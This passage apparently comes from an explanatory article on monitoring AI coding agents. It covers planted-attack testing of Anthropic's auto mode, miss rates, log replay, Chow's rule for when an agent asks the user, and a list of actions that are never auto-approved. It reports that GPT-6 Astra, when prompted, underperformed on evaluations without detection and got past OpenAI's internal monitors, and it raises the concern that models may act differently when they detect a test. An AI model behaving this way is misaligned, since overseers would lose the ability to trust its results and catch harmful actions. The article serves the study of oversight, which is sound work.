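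Planting harmful actions takes much less work. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted actions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would catch more than 99% of similar actions. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after seeing some of these attacks, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement was not just memorisation. But planted attacks can only test for harms that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests did not cover.

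### Reasons for more worry, and for less

An X-ray looks the same whatever threshold the hospital has chosen, but a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test, or choose a harmful action that its monitor is likely to accept. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to. These artificial tests don't show that the model would do this unprompted, but they do make the statistics above less reassuring. A sensitivity of 99% on planted actions means little if the model has learned to disguise its real harmful actions, and a random sample looks harmless if reviewers can't recognise the harm in it.

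People who oversee agents also have advantages that hospitals lack. If the company has kept full logs, engineers can recreate the situation that led to a suspicious action and rerun the agent a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which no hospital can do with a patient. Engineers can also turn a failure into a permanent test for the next version, as OpenAI did after pausing its long-running model, and try a stricter threshold on last month's logs before applying it to anyone's work.

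Many of an agent's mistakes can also be undone, which changes how likely a mistake must be before the agent should ask the user. Under Chow's rule, if a question takes three minutes of the user's time and a mistake takes 15 minutes to undo, the agent should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If the mistake would destroy a database that takes 500 hours to rebuild, the agent should ask when the chance is above 1 in 10,000.

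Sending every irreversible action to a person would be simpler, but it would require more review time than the original flags did. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic measured, reviewers would have to check 8,000 of the million actions, which would take 400 hours a day. Most of these approval requests would also be routine, so reviewers would soon be approving nearly all of them.

Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time, and some mistakes can't be undone. Once a password or a company's source code is public, deleting the file does not make it secret again. Auto mode therefore has a list of actions it should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to switch auto mode off or type the command themselves, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "approve".
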